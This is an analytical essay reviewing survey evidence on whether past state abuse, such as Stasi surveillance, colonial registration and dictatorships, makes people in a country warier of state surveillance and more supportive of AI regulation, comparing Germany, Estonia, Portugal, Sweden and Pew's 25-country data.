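# How national experience of state abuse shapes attitudes to AI regulation

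## How past state abuse could shape views on AI law

Democracies have begun to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and these laws differ in how far they limit the state's own use of AI. Politicians, judges and journalists often attribute these differences to history. In their view, people whose government once abused its power over them want stricter AI law than people with a less abusive past. State abuse is harm that a government does to the people it governs through spying, forced registration, propaganda or repression. A legacy is an effect of past state abuse on present attitudes or laws, beyond what present conditions explain.

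Germany is the standard example. Zinn (2026), in *Why Germans value data protection so much*, traces German caution about video surveillance and facial recognition to two dictatorships that collected data in order to persecute people: the Nazi state and communist East Germany, with its secret police, the Stasi. The magazine TIME has a popular version in which the West German state of Hesse responded to state spying when it passed an early data protection law in 1970. (Data protection law limits how states and companies may collect, use and share information about people.)

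If Germans regulate AI strictly because of the Stasi, then Germans, or at least German lawmakers, would have to want tighter limits than their counterparts in similar countries that had no comparable secret police. East Germans, who lived under the Stasi, should also be warier of AI than West Germans. These differences would have to remain after accounting for wealth, education, trust in the current government and membership of the European Union. There would also have to be some way in which the experience has continued to influence attitudes since 1989.

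The idea that Germany's history of state abuse makes Germans favor AI regulation looks shaky in places. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that Germans agreed less strongly that AI requires regulation than Americans, Britons or Chinese did. In 1983 a West German court, not an East German one, first named the right to informational self-determination, a person's constitutional right to decide who may use information about them. The same EU AI Act binds both Germany and Sweden. In *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen*, Pitz (2026) reported that the parliament of Saxony, in the former East Germany, gave the state's police sweeping surveillance powers in June 2026. Germany's past may still affect its views on AI law, but the effect would have to be more specific than the general idea suggests.

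### Three kinds of state abuse

When most people think of state abuse, they think of authoritarian surveillance, which used to need a great deal of labour. By Zinn's figures, the Stasi had more than 90,000 official staff and around 190,000 unofficial ones by 1989, about one East German in sixty. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI cuts the cost and labour of surveillance on that scale. Software can search camera footage for a face or sort through messages without needing an informer.

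Colonial governments in India, Kenya and South Africa recorded their subjects, in part by fingerprint, and used the records to control where people worked and travelled. An official with a paper register had to find the right entry and match it to the person in front of him, which a biometric system does in seconds for millions of people. Zinn recounts that registration also helped the Nazi regime to prepare the Holocaust. The 1939 census required people to state their descent and "race" on a supplementary card, and the regime used the resulting register in its preparations.

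Wartime propaganda, as in Japan and Germany, depended on writers, film studios and censors. AI systems now write persuasive text and make convincing pictures and voices for almost nothing, and they can fit the message to the reader.

Memories of different kinds of state abuse are relevant to different AI laws. Memories of secret police bear most directly on laws about live facial recognition, which identifies people in public places as cameras film them. Memories of colonial passes bear on laws about digital identity schemes. The effect of remembering propaganda is harder to predict, because someone who remembers it might want the state to ban AI-made falsehoods, or might fear any government office with the power to decide what is false.

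### How the past could reach the present

The simplest way past state abuse could shape views on AI law is through the memories of people who lived through it, but fewer of them remain as time passes. In 2026, an East German who was 18 when the Berlin Wall fell is about 55, and a German who was 18 at the end of the Second World War is about 99. People also draw different lessons from what they remember. In *Dictators and Their Subjects*, Neundorf and Pop-Eleches (2020) distinguish people who adopt a regime's worldview, people who reject it and embrace the opposite, and people who withdraw from politics altogether. In their account, political attitudes form mostly in youth and shape how people interpret later events.

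Families and schools can pass on lessons about a dictatorship to people who never lived under it, but those lessons may differ. The dictatorship writes the textbooks, while a church or a parent may teach something else. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches treat these as competing efforts to shape the same person. After the regime falls, the new government also tries to shape people's views. Its success depends on how committed its leaders are to the new values and how well it performs compared with the old regime.

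Past state abuse can still influence a country's institutions even when nobody remembers it. Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974, and the constitution of 1976 recognised rights over personal data. *The Surveillance Survival Paradox* (Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin, 2025) describes a 2022 decision by the country's data protection authority that forbade telephone companies to keep customers' location and traffic records. According to the AI Justice Atlas, Germany's Constitutional Court has relied on the right to informational self-determination to set strict requirements for police and intelligence powers that include AI. A judge can apply such a right without remembering the abuse behind it or sharing the public's opinions, which is one reason courts and voters in the same country can disagree sharply.

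Activists and politicians can bring up the past when it suits a present cause. *40 Years of the German Privacy Movement* (2020), a history from the viewpoint of a campaign group, describes how campaigners combined mass demonstrations under the motto "Freedom not Fear" with complaints to the Constitutional Court. In October 2025 Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, urged Germany to resist an EU proposal for scanning private messages, possibly with AI. Her statement, *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance* (2025), credits Germany with "drawing on its own history" in defence of privacy. ASIS International reported that Germany then said it would not agree to such scanning. But Germany had already opposed the plan for years, so the episode shows how campaigners use history but gives very little evidence about whether it works.

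Campaigners also don't need to invoke a past dictatorship. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes how people who lack direct experience of AI in politics judge it by famous cases, such as Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns. When people judge AI, they may think of a recent company scandal instead of an older state crime.

### Wariness, habituation and trust

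The German story is an example of the wariness hypothesis, which is that people and lawmakers in countries with a record of state abuse want tighter limits on state power over data and AI. The opposing habituation hypothesis is that life under an abusive state leaves people used to surveillance or resigned to it.

Both reactions are psychologically plausible. In *Echoes of the Past*, Nikolova and Popova (2023) describe the same two reactions in attitudes to free speech. Under the resistance channel, people who lose a freedom learn its value. Under the repression channel, people survive by conforming, and the freedom comes to matter less to them, even after the danger has gone. They also describe believers, who willingly gave up civil liberties for the sake of a communist society. In *Legacies of Surveillance in Post-Communist Societies*, Svenonius and Björklund expected modern surveillance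 systems to stir memories of the communist past and noted with some surprise that this did not always happen.

A third possibility is that people base their views on AI law on their present government, and history matters little. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece. India was a British colony until 1947 and Greece had a military dictatorship until 1974, so a record of state abuse does not by itself explain the difference between them.

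Trust is hard to separate from history, though. Nikolova and Popova cite earlier research in which past Stasi surveillance was still associated with lower trust decades later. If abuse lowers trust, and low trust makes people wary of police AI, then abuse affects their attitudes through trust. A researcher who compares only people with equal trust would miss that part of the effect.

Distrust of government could also affect a person's support for AI regulation in opposite ways. Someone who distrusts the government may want strict limits on its cameras but doubt that it can write sensible rules for anyone else. That may be why Lundgren and Tallberg, comparing people within each country, found no relation between trust in government and general support for AI regulation.

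### Three ways to test for a legacy

Researchers can compare countries, but there are few of them and they differ in many ways. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2019 survey by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel in which 67% of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, against 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. Germany's low figure could reflect wariness and China's high figure could reflect habituation, but four results are too few to establish which explanation is right.

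Comparing more countries helps to a limited extent. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys from 47 countries and found that people in less democratic ones accept AI more, possibly because they are used to opaque decisions. The association shrank by about two thirds when they controlled for income, education, age, gender and familiarity with AI, and with only 47 cases they could not add many more controls. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Institutions and Consumers' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries*, likewise found less favorable views of AI in developed Western economies, which tend to be rich, educated and democratic. The more basic problem for the historical claim is that Kiss and Rosa-García measured democracy in 2024, with a check against 2017. By that measure, Germany and Portugal count as democracies much as Sweden does, although Germany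 was a dictatorship in 1940 and Portugal was one in 1970.

Comparing generations is a more direct way to study the effect of experience, since older people in a post-authoritarian democracy (one that replaced a dictatorship, one-party state or military regime within living memory) lived under the old regime and younger people did not. But age itself could also affect their attitudes. Kalmus and colleagues surveyed two generations in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden and found the older one more tolerant of state surveillance online. Because the gap also appeared in Sweden, a long democracy (one with no dictatorship or foreign occupation since 1945), age is a more likely explanation than habituation to surveillance under authoritarian rule.

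In *Communist Legacies and Left-Authoritarianism*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2019) use a finer measure, the number of years each person had lived under communism. Across 157 surveys from 88 countries, people who had lived under it longer were more likely to combine left-wing views with weak support for democracy. They also checked whether the gap with other countries was larger among older cohorts and narrowed over time, as it should if the people who carry the legacy are dying out. The method still relies on comparisons between countries, because two people of the same age who never left the same country have usually spent the same number of years under its regime.

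The remaining option is to compare places within one country, which holds much of the law and language constant. Researchers' favourite case is divided Germany. Nikolova and Popova found that East Germans were less likely than West Germans to rank free speech as a key priority for government, and that the gap narrowed only slowly after reunification. This comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of spying, because East Germans had also lived with a different economy, school system and ideology. So they also compared East German counties with different densities of Stasi spies, and found no effect on free-speech values. In Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, however, a family's own experience of repression was associated with placing less value on free speech. This is some evidence that repression affects these values, and it suggests that what happened to people's parents matters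 more than what happened in their district.

It is doubtful how far such findings apply to other countries. East Germany was the only Soviet satellite to join a rich neighbouring democracy, which steered its transition. About a fifth of its population left before the Wall went up, and if those most hostile to the regime were the most likely to leave, the people who stayed were an unusual group. Ordinary polls also include too few East Germans for a reliable comparison. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) on AI includes 218 East Germans in a sample of 1,001, so any figure for the East has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

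### Rules for companies and limits on the state

"AI regulation" covers both rules for companies and limits on the state's own use of AI. For instance, a government can make an employer explain how its software ranks job applicants, and a legislature or court can forbid the police to run live facial recognition. Past state abuse gives people an obvious reason to want limits on the state, but not to want stricter rules for companies. It may even give them a reason to want fewer rules for companies, since the state usually enforces them.

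People's attitudes to tracking by companies do differ from their attitudes to monitoring by the state. In the survey by Kalmus and colleagues, the younger generation was more relaxed about tracking by companies, while the older generation was more relaxed about monitoring by the state. Governments can also treat the two separately. In a speech covered by heise online's *New Digital Minister*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for data protection and AI rules that are friendlier to innovation. This would ease the burden on companies without changing the constitutional limits on the police.

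Many surveys don't distinguish between regulating the state's AI and regulating companies' AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people whether AI "requires regulation", without saying whose AI. They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, to show how much each feature matters. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. On average, respondents preferred that governments rather than firms write the rules on AI in policing. But no proposal included a rule that a court would enforce against the government, so a person who feared the police could not choose one. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) is more useful for this question. Jungherr surveyed 9,000 people in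 nine countries about police and military AI, and he examines how general expectations of technology translate into support for particular uses by the state.

Most of the available evidence concerns surveillance or how warmly people feel about AI in general. Few studies directly test whether a country's history affects support for AI regulation. In the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India. Among the six democracies, support was highest in the two without a dictatorship or colonial rule in living memory, which is the reverse of what the wariness hypothesis predicts. But support also rose with income and education, and the study did not measure past abuse, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of history.

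Few researchers ask people about the past itself. *Nteasee* (2024), a study of AI in African health care, did ask 672 people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda whether they saw any connection between AI and colonialism. But even a clear yes would not show what law, if any, the respondent wanted, or whether they thought it should bind foreign companies or their own government.

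## Do people from former dictatorships distrust state surveillance?

Surveys about surveillance test the wariness hypothesis better than surveys about AI regulation in general, because they measure views on what powers the state itself should have. The results of three European surveys seem to conflict. In one, people in most post-communist countries supported surveillance less than people in western and northern Europe did. In another, experience of a past dictatorship was unrelated to how people viewed surveillance. In a third, people who recalled being watched by communist secret services worried more about intelligence agencies today. These results can all be true, because differences between countries need not come from their residents' memories.

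### Lower support in post-communist countries

The widest evidence comes from the International Social Survey Programme's *Role of Government I-V*, a survey series on what the state should do. National teams in the 2016 round used a common source text, the *2016 Role of Government questionnaire* (2015). In that round, 20,153 people in 19 European countries said whether their government should have the right to tap phones, use video surveillance, monitor the internet, and secretly collect information about people at home and abroad. On average, 69.5% approved of phone tapping and 68.4% of video surveillance, but only 33.5% approved of internet monitoring.

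The wording of the questions probably explains some of that gap. The International Social Survey Programme asked about phone tapping in a case of suspected terrorism, whereas the internet question asked about monitoring e-mails and other online information without giving a reason. High support for phone tapping therefore doesn't mean that most Europeans would let the police tap anyone's phone.

Czechs, Slovaks and Slovenes gave below-average support to all five powers. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Germany were below average on four of the five. Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France and Sweden were above average on all five. Overall support was highest in Belgium, Britain and Sweden. This pattern roughly matches the wariness hypothesis and is the opposite of what the habituation hypothesis predicts.

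Some countries don't fit the pattern well. Communist rule can't fully explain Germany's low support, since most Germans live in the former West. Iceland and Switzerland are long-standing democracies, but Iceland had some of the lowest support in Europe and Switzerland was below average on three of the five powers. Nazi Germany occupied Belgium, Denmark and France during the Second World War, yet people there now approve of surveillance more than most Europeans do.

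### Communism, corruption or terrorism

Regressions on these answers can't confirm a communist legacy, although the researchers who ran them concluded that they did. Each of the five models, one for each power, includes a separate indicator for every country, which absorbs whatever makes people there answer differently on average, including communism, wealth, recent terrorism and the translation of the question. None of the models has a variable for a communist past. The claim of a legacy is based on the national averages, which show that many of the countries with low support used to be communist.

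In the models, people who thought more of their politicians were corrupt were less willing to give the government surveillance powers. The relationship was statistically significant for every power except collecting information about people abroad. One plausible reason is that people expect corrupt politicians to use wiretaps against their rivals.

Corruption could explain some of the difference between east and west. *Legacies of Surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe* (2018), a conference presentation, lists high corruption and low trust among the region's common features. But the regressions only show that corruption matters among people in the same country, because the country indicators absorb the national averages. Researchers would have to compare the gap between Slovakia and Sweden before and after accounting for corruption to learn how much of it comes from corruption. Corruption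 may also have roots in communist rule, but a Slovak who opposes wiretaps because politicians take bribes is still reacting to how current politicians behave.

Age also counts against the idea that memories of communism cause the distrust. Older people were more approving of all five powers, even though in post-communist countries they are the ones who remember communism. This evidence is not decisive, because the models estimate a single age effect for all 19 countries. If older people in the east were warier than younger ones, the opposite pattern elsewhere could hide it.

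Terrorism may have raised support for surveillance in some western countries. Terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016, and both France and Belgium had above-average support for every surveillance power. Interview dates also varied. According to GESIS, a German social science data archive, interviews in Slovenia ended in February 2016, before the Brussels attack, while those in Sweden ran from October to December 2016. But Slovaks were interviewed in October and November, at almost the same time as Swedes, and were still among the least supportive.

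The only analysis that tested directly for a communist past used the 2016 round to compare 29 countries around the world. It found no significant relationship between a communist past and acceptance of surveillance, so it doesn't support the claim that such a past makes people warier. People in countries with a record of terrorism were more accepting. The analysis covered only internet monitoring and the secret collection of information at home, and with 29 countries it could easily have missed a moderate effect of communism. It also controlled for how liberal and democratic each country is now, which would hide any effect that communism has through the quality of present institutions.

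The same researchers looked at how people respond to a national security justification by comparing the question on internet monitoring, which gave no justification, with the question on collecting information, which mentioned national security. Swedes and Norwegians were much more favourable to the surveillance justified by national security, while people in Hungary, India and Turkey were less favourable to it. The comparison is imperfect because the two questions also describe different kinds of surveillance. But the response to the justification varied with a country's present level of liberal democracy, and a communist past made no significant difference.

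People who disapprove of surveillance in a survey may still not resist it in practice. Kovanič (2020), in *Individual Experiences of Surveillance*, describes how cameras spread quickly through Slovakia's public spaces around the turn of the millennium, and links this to low resistance to surveillance technology in post-communist societies. Yet Slovaks' support for video surveillance was below average in 2016. They may have disliked the cameras but seen no point in protesting.

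### Two generations in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden

To separate the effect of experience from that of nationality, researchers need to know what each person went through. Kalmus and colleagues asked about this when they surveyed 3,221 internet users in autumn 2020. The older group, born between 1946 and 1953, grew up under Soviet rule in Estonia, a right-wing dictatorship in Portugal and a democracy in Sweden. The younger group, born between 1988 and 1995, came of age in a democracy in all three countries. The figures below include both people who knew someone personally and people who had only heard stories about such cases.

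| Experience | Estonia, older | Portugal, older | Sweden, older | Estonia, younger | Portugal, younger | Sweden, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew or had heard of someone who hid political or religious practices | 56% | 51% | 21% | 44% | 35% | 41% |
| Knew or had heard of someone who lost a chance to travel, study or work because of what the authorities knew about them | 60% | 45% | 18% | 36% | 24% | 37% |
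| Had heard jokes or rumours about state surveillance | 60% | 72% | 35% | 65% | 58% | 65% |

The differences are large and in the expected direction among older people, but smaller among younger people. Young Swedes reported more experience than young Portuguese on all three questions. Kalmus and colleagues suggest that this reflects Sweden's debate over a 2008 law that widened the monitoring of phone and internet traffic crossing its territory. So the questions measure exposure to stories about surveillance in general, not only experience of a dictatorship.

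These experiences did not predict tolerance of surveillance by the state or companies in any of the three countries. They therefore can't explain why older people tolerated state surveillance more than younger people did.

In *An Authoritarian Personality for the 21st Century*, Bolin explains that the team measured tolerance of state surveillance by asking people to rate five statements. One was that the authorities have every right to monitor online communication to prevent terrorist attacks, violent protests or foreign interference. Another concerned the use of drones, apps and location data to stop the spread of disease. The survey took place during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which was most dangerous for older people, so the statement about disease could have widened the gap between the generations.

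The main predictors of tolerance of state surveillance were older age, trust in state institutions, tolerance of tracking by companies and what Bolin calls a pro-authoritarian attitude. The team measured this attitude by asking whether the country needs a strong government and whether it needs law and order instead of civil rights. Exposure to stories of past surveillance did not predict tolerance.

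Experience of dictatorship also does not explain the differences between the countries. Bolin reports that older Portuguese were less tolerant of state surveillance than young Estonians and about as tolerant as young Swedes. If growing up under a dictatorship had a uniform effect, older Portuguese would differ from young Swedes, who have always lived in a democracy.

*Social Media Surveillance and Experiences of Authoritarianism*, the final report of a project funded by the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, which also published it, describes much smaller differences between countries than the researchers had expected from the countries' histories. Education did more to explain people's attitudes. The researchers had also assumed that experience of state repression would affect views of surveillance by companies, but they found no evidence that it did.

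### The "surveillance survival paradox"

Kalmus and colleagues nevertheless propose that past surveillance makes people more relaxed about surveillance today. They call this the "surveillance survival paradox". Someone who got through a regime that could ruin their life may feel they can easily cope with cameras and data collection in a democracy. This is a version of the habituation hypothesis, although these people are unimpressed by today's surveillance more than they are used to it.

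The idea rests mainly on interviews with 71 people from the same generations. Many older Estonians had suffered under Soviet surveillance, most often through a ban on foreign travel, and talked about it with humour. They thought the authorities can find out more now than they could then, but the consequences are less dangerous. In several cases, those who had suffered most were the most relaxed. One man whom the Soviet authorities had barred from leaving the country for seven years dismissed complaints about privacy as whining.

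Many older Portuguese, by contrast, saw no connection between the dictatorship and modern surveillance. One man said the political system had been different then, and that he now had cameras in his own house. The older women mostly said they knew no stories about the period, then fell silent. One recalled that her father listened to Radio Moscow and that nobody could mention it outside the home, which had made her afraid of everything. These accounts suggest that some people's memories of a dictatorship, even vivid ones, have little influence on their opinions about cameras or phone data.

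The survey gives the paradox little support. If surviving harsh surveillance made people more tolerant of surveillance, those with more experience of it should have been more tolerant, but they were not. Older Swedes were more tolerant than younger Swedes without having survived anything similar. Kalmus and colleagues suggest that older Swedes may have compared their own state with the neighbouring Soviet Union, which younger Swedes could not do. That is possible, but it would extend the paradox to almost any European over 70, whether or not they had lived under a dictatorship. A simpler explanation is that older people tend to value security more and think they have nothing to hide, as many of them said in the interviews.

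The survey left out people who don't use the internet, who are more likely to be old. It also grouped people who had heard a story about a stranger with people whose brother had lost a university place, so it could miss an effect limited to direct victims.

### People who recall being watched

The survey by Svenonius and Björklund can detect an effect of personal experience, because it asked people what had happened to them. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers spoke face to face with 3,034 people in Estonia, Poland and Serbia. They read out methods that the secret services had used before 1989 or 1990 and asked people whether they recalled being subjected to any of them.

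*Legacies of Surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe*, which presents results from this survey, sets a strict test for a legacy. The views of people who were under surveillance must differ from those of their neighbours in a way that other factors cannot explain. Low support for surveillance in a post-communist country does not meet this test on its own.

Among people who recalled surveillance, 35.9% were highly worried about surveillance by intelligence agencies, compared with 23.0% of the others. They were also slightly more enthusiastic about democracy and, perhaps surprisingly, felt more secure in general. According to *Legacies of Surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe*, age, trust in institutions and perceptions of corruption do not explain the effect of having been watched. This is the best evidence for the wariness hypothesis in any of the three surveys.

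It is still hard to know whether the surveillance caused the worry. Some people who were watched never found out, and others may wrongly think they were targets. People who already fear intelligence agencies may be quicker to conclude that one used to follow them. The secret services also targeted dissidents, many of whom would probably have distrusted intelligence agencies anyway.

The result is compatible with the lack of an effect in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden because, as *Legacies of Surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe* points out, people who accept a need for surveillance may still worry about it. A person can be uneasy about intelligence agencies, for example, and still accept that they should monitor suspected terrorists. An older Estonian could have told one team that surveillance worried her and the other that she would tolerate it.

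### Trust in institutions

The three countries in this survey all once had communist governments, but trust in the government, police, intelligence agencies, tax authority and courts was highest in Estonia and lowest in Serbia. If a shared communist past determined how people think about surveillance, trust should affect their views in much the same way in all three countries.

In Estonia, Poland and Serbia, people who trusted institutions worried less about secret surveillance, and the relationship was strongest in Estonia. They were also less concerned about police cameras in public places in Estonia and Serbia, but not in Poland. In Poland and Serbia, people who trusted their family, neighbours and acquaintances were less concerned about both kinds of surveillance, whatever they thought of the state. In Estonia, that kind of trust had no separate effect once the analysis included trust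 in institutions.

Estonia shows how a state can win trust after severe abuse. Its government lets people see which organisations have used their data and ask why. Estonians who remember the Soviet secret police can therefore check what the state now does with their records, which the Soviet state would not have allowed.

The kind of trust people need before they accept surveillance may also depend on the technology. In a survey of nine EU countries, people were more willing to accept smart cameras, phone tracking and the inspection of internet traffic when they believed the security agencies meant well. For the more intrusive technologies, they also considered whether the agencies were competent and honest.

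But trust also explains little. Together with age, education and income, it accounted for roughly 5–10% of the variation in people's concern about surveillance in Estonia, and 1–5% in Poland and Serbia. Most of the variation within each country comes from factors the researchers did not measure.

### How much memory can explain

Personal memory of surveillance explains even less of the difference between countries, because few people have such memories. The significance test reported with the Estonian, Polish and Serbian figures implies that only about 140 of the 3,034 people interviewed, or roughly one in twenty, recalled being watched. They were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to be highly worried. Even if the surveillance caused all the extra worry, it would raise the share of the whole population that is highly worried by less than one percentage point, which is too little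 to notice in a comparison of national averages.

Second-hand memories are much more common, as the figures for older Estonians and Portuguese show, but they did not predict people's views. The low support for surveillance in countries such as Slovakia and Slovenia is therefore more likely to come from conditions that affect everyone there, whatever they or their parents went through. Of the conditions researchers have measured, corruption and distrust of institutions are the most likely causes, and past state abuse may have contributed to both. Shared conditions would also fit the finding that East German counties with more Stasi spies did not differ from others in how much people value free speech, since all of East Germany lived under the same institutions.

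If distrust of surveillance does come from corruption and weak institutions, young people who don't remember the dictatorship will share it, and it will fade only when they have a government they can trust.

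## Does a country's past predict its opinion of AI?

If state abuse makes people wary of AI in general, and not only of wiretaps and police cameras, people in post-authoritarian democracies should worry about AI more than people in long-established democracies. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) provides figures for a rough check. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

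### Worry about AI in 25 countries

The groups below are an informal classification of countries by their past. Poushter and colleagues did not group countries this way. The averages count each country equally, whatever its population.

| Group | Share more concerned than excited about AI | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Post-authoritarian democracies | Brazil 48%, Greece 47%, Argentina 39%, Spain 39%, Poland 37%, Hungary 33%, Indonesia 32%, South Korea 16% | 36% |
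| Long democracies | United States 50%, Australia 49%, Canada 45%, Britain 39%, France 35%, Netherlands 34%, Sweden 31% | 40% |
| Former colonies | Indonesia 32%, Kenya 31%, South Africa 30%, Nigeria 24%, India 19% | 27% |

People in post-authoritarian democracies worried slightly less than people in long democracies, the opposite of what the wariness hypothesis predicts. But a few countries account for the whole gap. Without South Korea, the average for post-authoritarian democracies rises to 39%. Without the United States and Australia, the average for long democracies falls to 37%. The United States and Australia were also the only countries where the pollsters used a standing panel whose members could answer online. Everywhere else, interviewers phoned or visited, and some people may admit to less worry when talking to a stranger.

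Countries also differ widely within each group. If we treat them as random samples of post-authoritarian and long-standing democracies, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 14 points less worry in post-authoritarian democracies to about 6 points more. Past authoritarian rule could easily have a small effect that these figures don't reveal, but they are harder to reconcile with a large effect that typically made people ten points more worried.

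Several countries are hard to place. West Germany was a democracy from 1949, but the East was a dictatorship until 1989. Italy and Japan had repressive governments until the end of the Second World War, but few people now remember them. Adding all three countries to the post-authoritarian democracies leaves that group's average at 36%, because Italians (50%) were much more worried than Germans (29%) or Japanese (28%). Adding them to the long democracies instead lowers that group's average to 39%. Indonesia belongs in two groups because it was a Dutch colony and later a dictatorship. South Africa, which had apartheid until the 1990s, and Nigeria, which had military governments until 1999, could also count as post-authoritarian. Mexico, Turkey and Israel are in none of the groups.

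A smaller share of people were mainly concerned about AI in Germany than in any of the seven long democracies, which fits poorly with the popular idea that memories of the Stasi make Germans wary of AI. However, more than half of Germans were equally concerned and excited.

Many people in former colonies knew little about AI, so the low levels of worry there may not be a sign of habituation. In Kenya, 49% had heard or read nothing about it, and in India only 14% had heard or read a lot. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer when asked how AI made them feel, which reduces the share who could count as worried. Awareness of AI is also strongly correlated with national income (0.81 across the 25 countries), so the effect of a colonial past is hard to separate from that of being poor.

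Worrying about AI also differs from wanting it regulated. A person may fear for their job but doubt that a law would save it, while an enthusiast may want rules that make AI safe to use. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and saying that it requires regulation was only 0.11. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also agreed most strongly that it requires regulation.

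### Older and younger people

Comparing generations gives a better test. In most of the 25 countries, people aged 50 and over were more worried about AI than people under 35. If memories of state abuse add to that worry, the gap between generations should be wider in post-authoritarian democracies.

This was true in six of the eight countries. The gap was 41 percentage points in Greece, 28 in Brazil, 26 in Argentina, 21 in Spain, 20 in Poland and 17 in Hungary, and averaged about 26. In the long democracies, it ranged from 7 points in the United States to 17 in France, and averaged about 14. This is the survey's best support for the wariness hypothesis.

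This explanation has several problems. Poushter and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between the generations in South Korea and Indonesia, even though everyone over 50 in those countries was at least 12 when the dictatorship ended. Greece had the widest gap, but people in their fifties there hardly remember the military regime. Italy and Japan both had gaps of 24 points, though almost nobody in either country has adult memories of the wartime regime.

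The wider gaps also come mainly from the young. Among people over 50, an average of 50% were mainly worried in the six countries and 47% in long democracies. Among people under 35, the averages were 24% in the six countries and 33% in long democracies. A defender of the wariness hypothesis could reply that the figure for the young is how low worry would be in these countries if nobody remembered a dictatorship. But young Greeks and young Americans differ in many other ways, including how they expect AI to affect their careers.

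Unfamiliarity with AI may explain part of the pattern. In Greece, 68% of people under 35 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 20% of people over 50, and Greeks who were online less often were much more worried than those who were online almost constantly. But unfamiliarity can't easily explain all of the pattern, because the generation gap in awareness was almost as large in the long-standing democracies (29 points on average) as in the six post-authoritarian ones (32 points).

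### Trust in a country's own regulators

People who fear their government might doubt that it can regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The average share who did was 48% in the eight post-authoritarian democracies, 57% in the seven long democracies and 65% in the five former colonies.

The nine-point gap in trust between post-authoritarian and long-standing democracies fits the wariness hypothesis, but it comes from Greece (22%), Argentina (33%) and Brazil (36%). In Spain, Poland, Hungary and South Korea, between 53% and 56% trusted their country, about the same as in Sweden (55%) and Britain (57%). In Indonesia, a dictatorship until 1998, the figure was 74%. Greece, Argentina and Brazil have all had severe economic crises this century, which could have lowered trust regardless of their past dictatorships.

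In Germany, 70% of people trusted their country, a higher share than in most countries, compared with only 44% in the United States. This gap is surprising if memories of the Nazi state and the Stasi still made Germans suspicious of government. Germans may trust their state because the post-war constitution and courts restrain it. In that case, the past would have produced strong institutions that now make people less wary.

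Trust in one's own country to regulate AI was highest in India, at 89%. In Nigeria, only 46% trusted their own country to do so, while 79% trusted the United States, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the EU. These figures do not suggest that colonial rule left Nigerians suspicious of foreign powers.

Trust also varies with current politics. In most of the countries, Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Trust was also usually higher among people excited about AI. In Greece, 51% of those mainly excited trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those mainly concerned. People in the same country share a national history, so that history can't explain why they disagree.

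A second international poll had similar results. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* includes a spring 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was among the highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), both former colonies, and lowest in the United States (31%).

### Present democracy and past abuse

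Kiss and Rosa-García made a more formal comparison than these averages. They used an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries to measure how far people accepted the use of AI, then compared each country's result with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The index runs from 0 to 10 and combines 60 indicators on subjects such as elections, civil liberties and the working of government.

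In the first model, which has no controls, acceptance of AI was 0.133 points lower for each additional point on the democracy index. The difference shrank to 0.066 points with controls for the age, sex, education and income of each country's people, and to 0.034 with controls instead for their knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it. With both sets of controls it was 0.046, so a country five points higher on the index would have acceptance about 0.23 points lower on the reported 1–7 scale, compared with 0.67 in the first model.

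The remaining association was statistically significant, and it persisted when Kiss and Rosa-García excluded China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had unusually low democracy scores. But the association between democracy and people's trust in AI systems was no longer significant after all the controls.

The sample may exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries. Stanford HAI notes that the survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. This could explain why respondents in emerging economies seemed familiar with AI, while Kenyans and Indians whom the Pew Research Center interviewed face to face had heard little about it.

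Kiss and Rosa-García suggest two other reasons for the association, besides people in less democratic countries being used to opaque decisions. People there may defer to authority, or they may defend the system they live under and extend the same tolerance to opaque software. All three reasons fit the habituation hypothesis for people who live under an undemocratic government now. They apply much less to a Spaniard or a Pole who has had decades of free elections and a free press. For a past regime to still affect attitudes to AI, the habit would have to outlast the regime, and the democracy index can't show whether it does.

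Many countries with low scores today also had abusive governments a generation ago. To find out whether past abuse matters separately, researchers would need to add a measure of it, such as years of dictatorship since 1945, and compare countries that are about equally democratic now. The survey data make this possible, because the 47 countries include more than a dozen post-authoritarian democracies, such as Estonia, Romania, Chile and Portugal. Kiss and Rosa-García have published their data and code, so the test would not be difficult to run.

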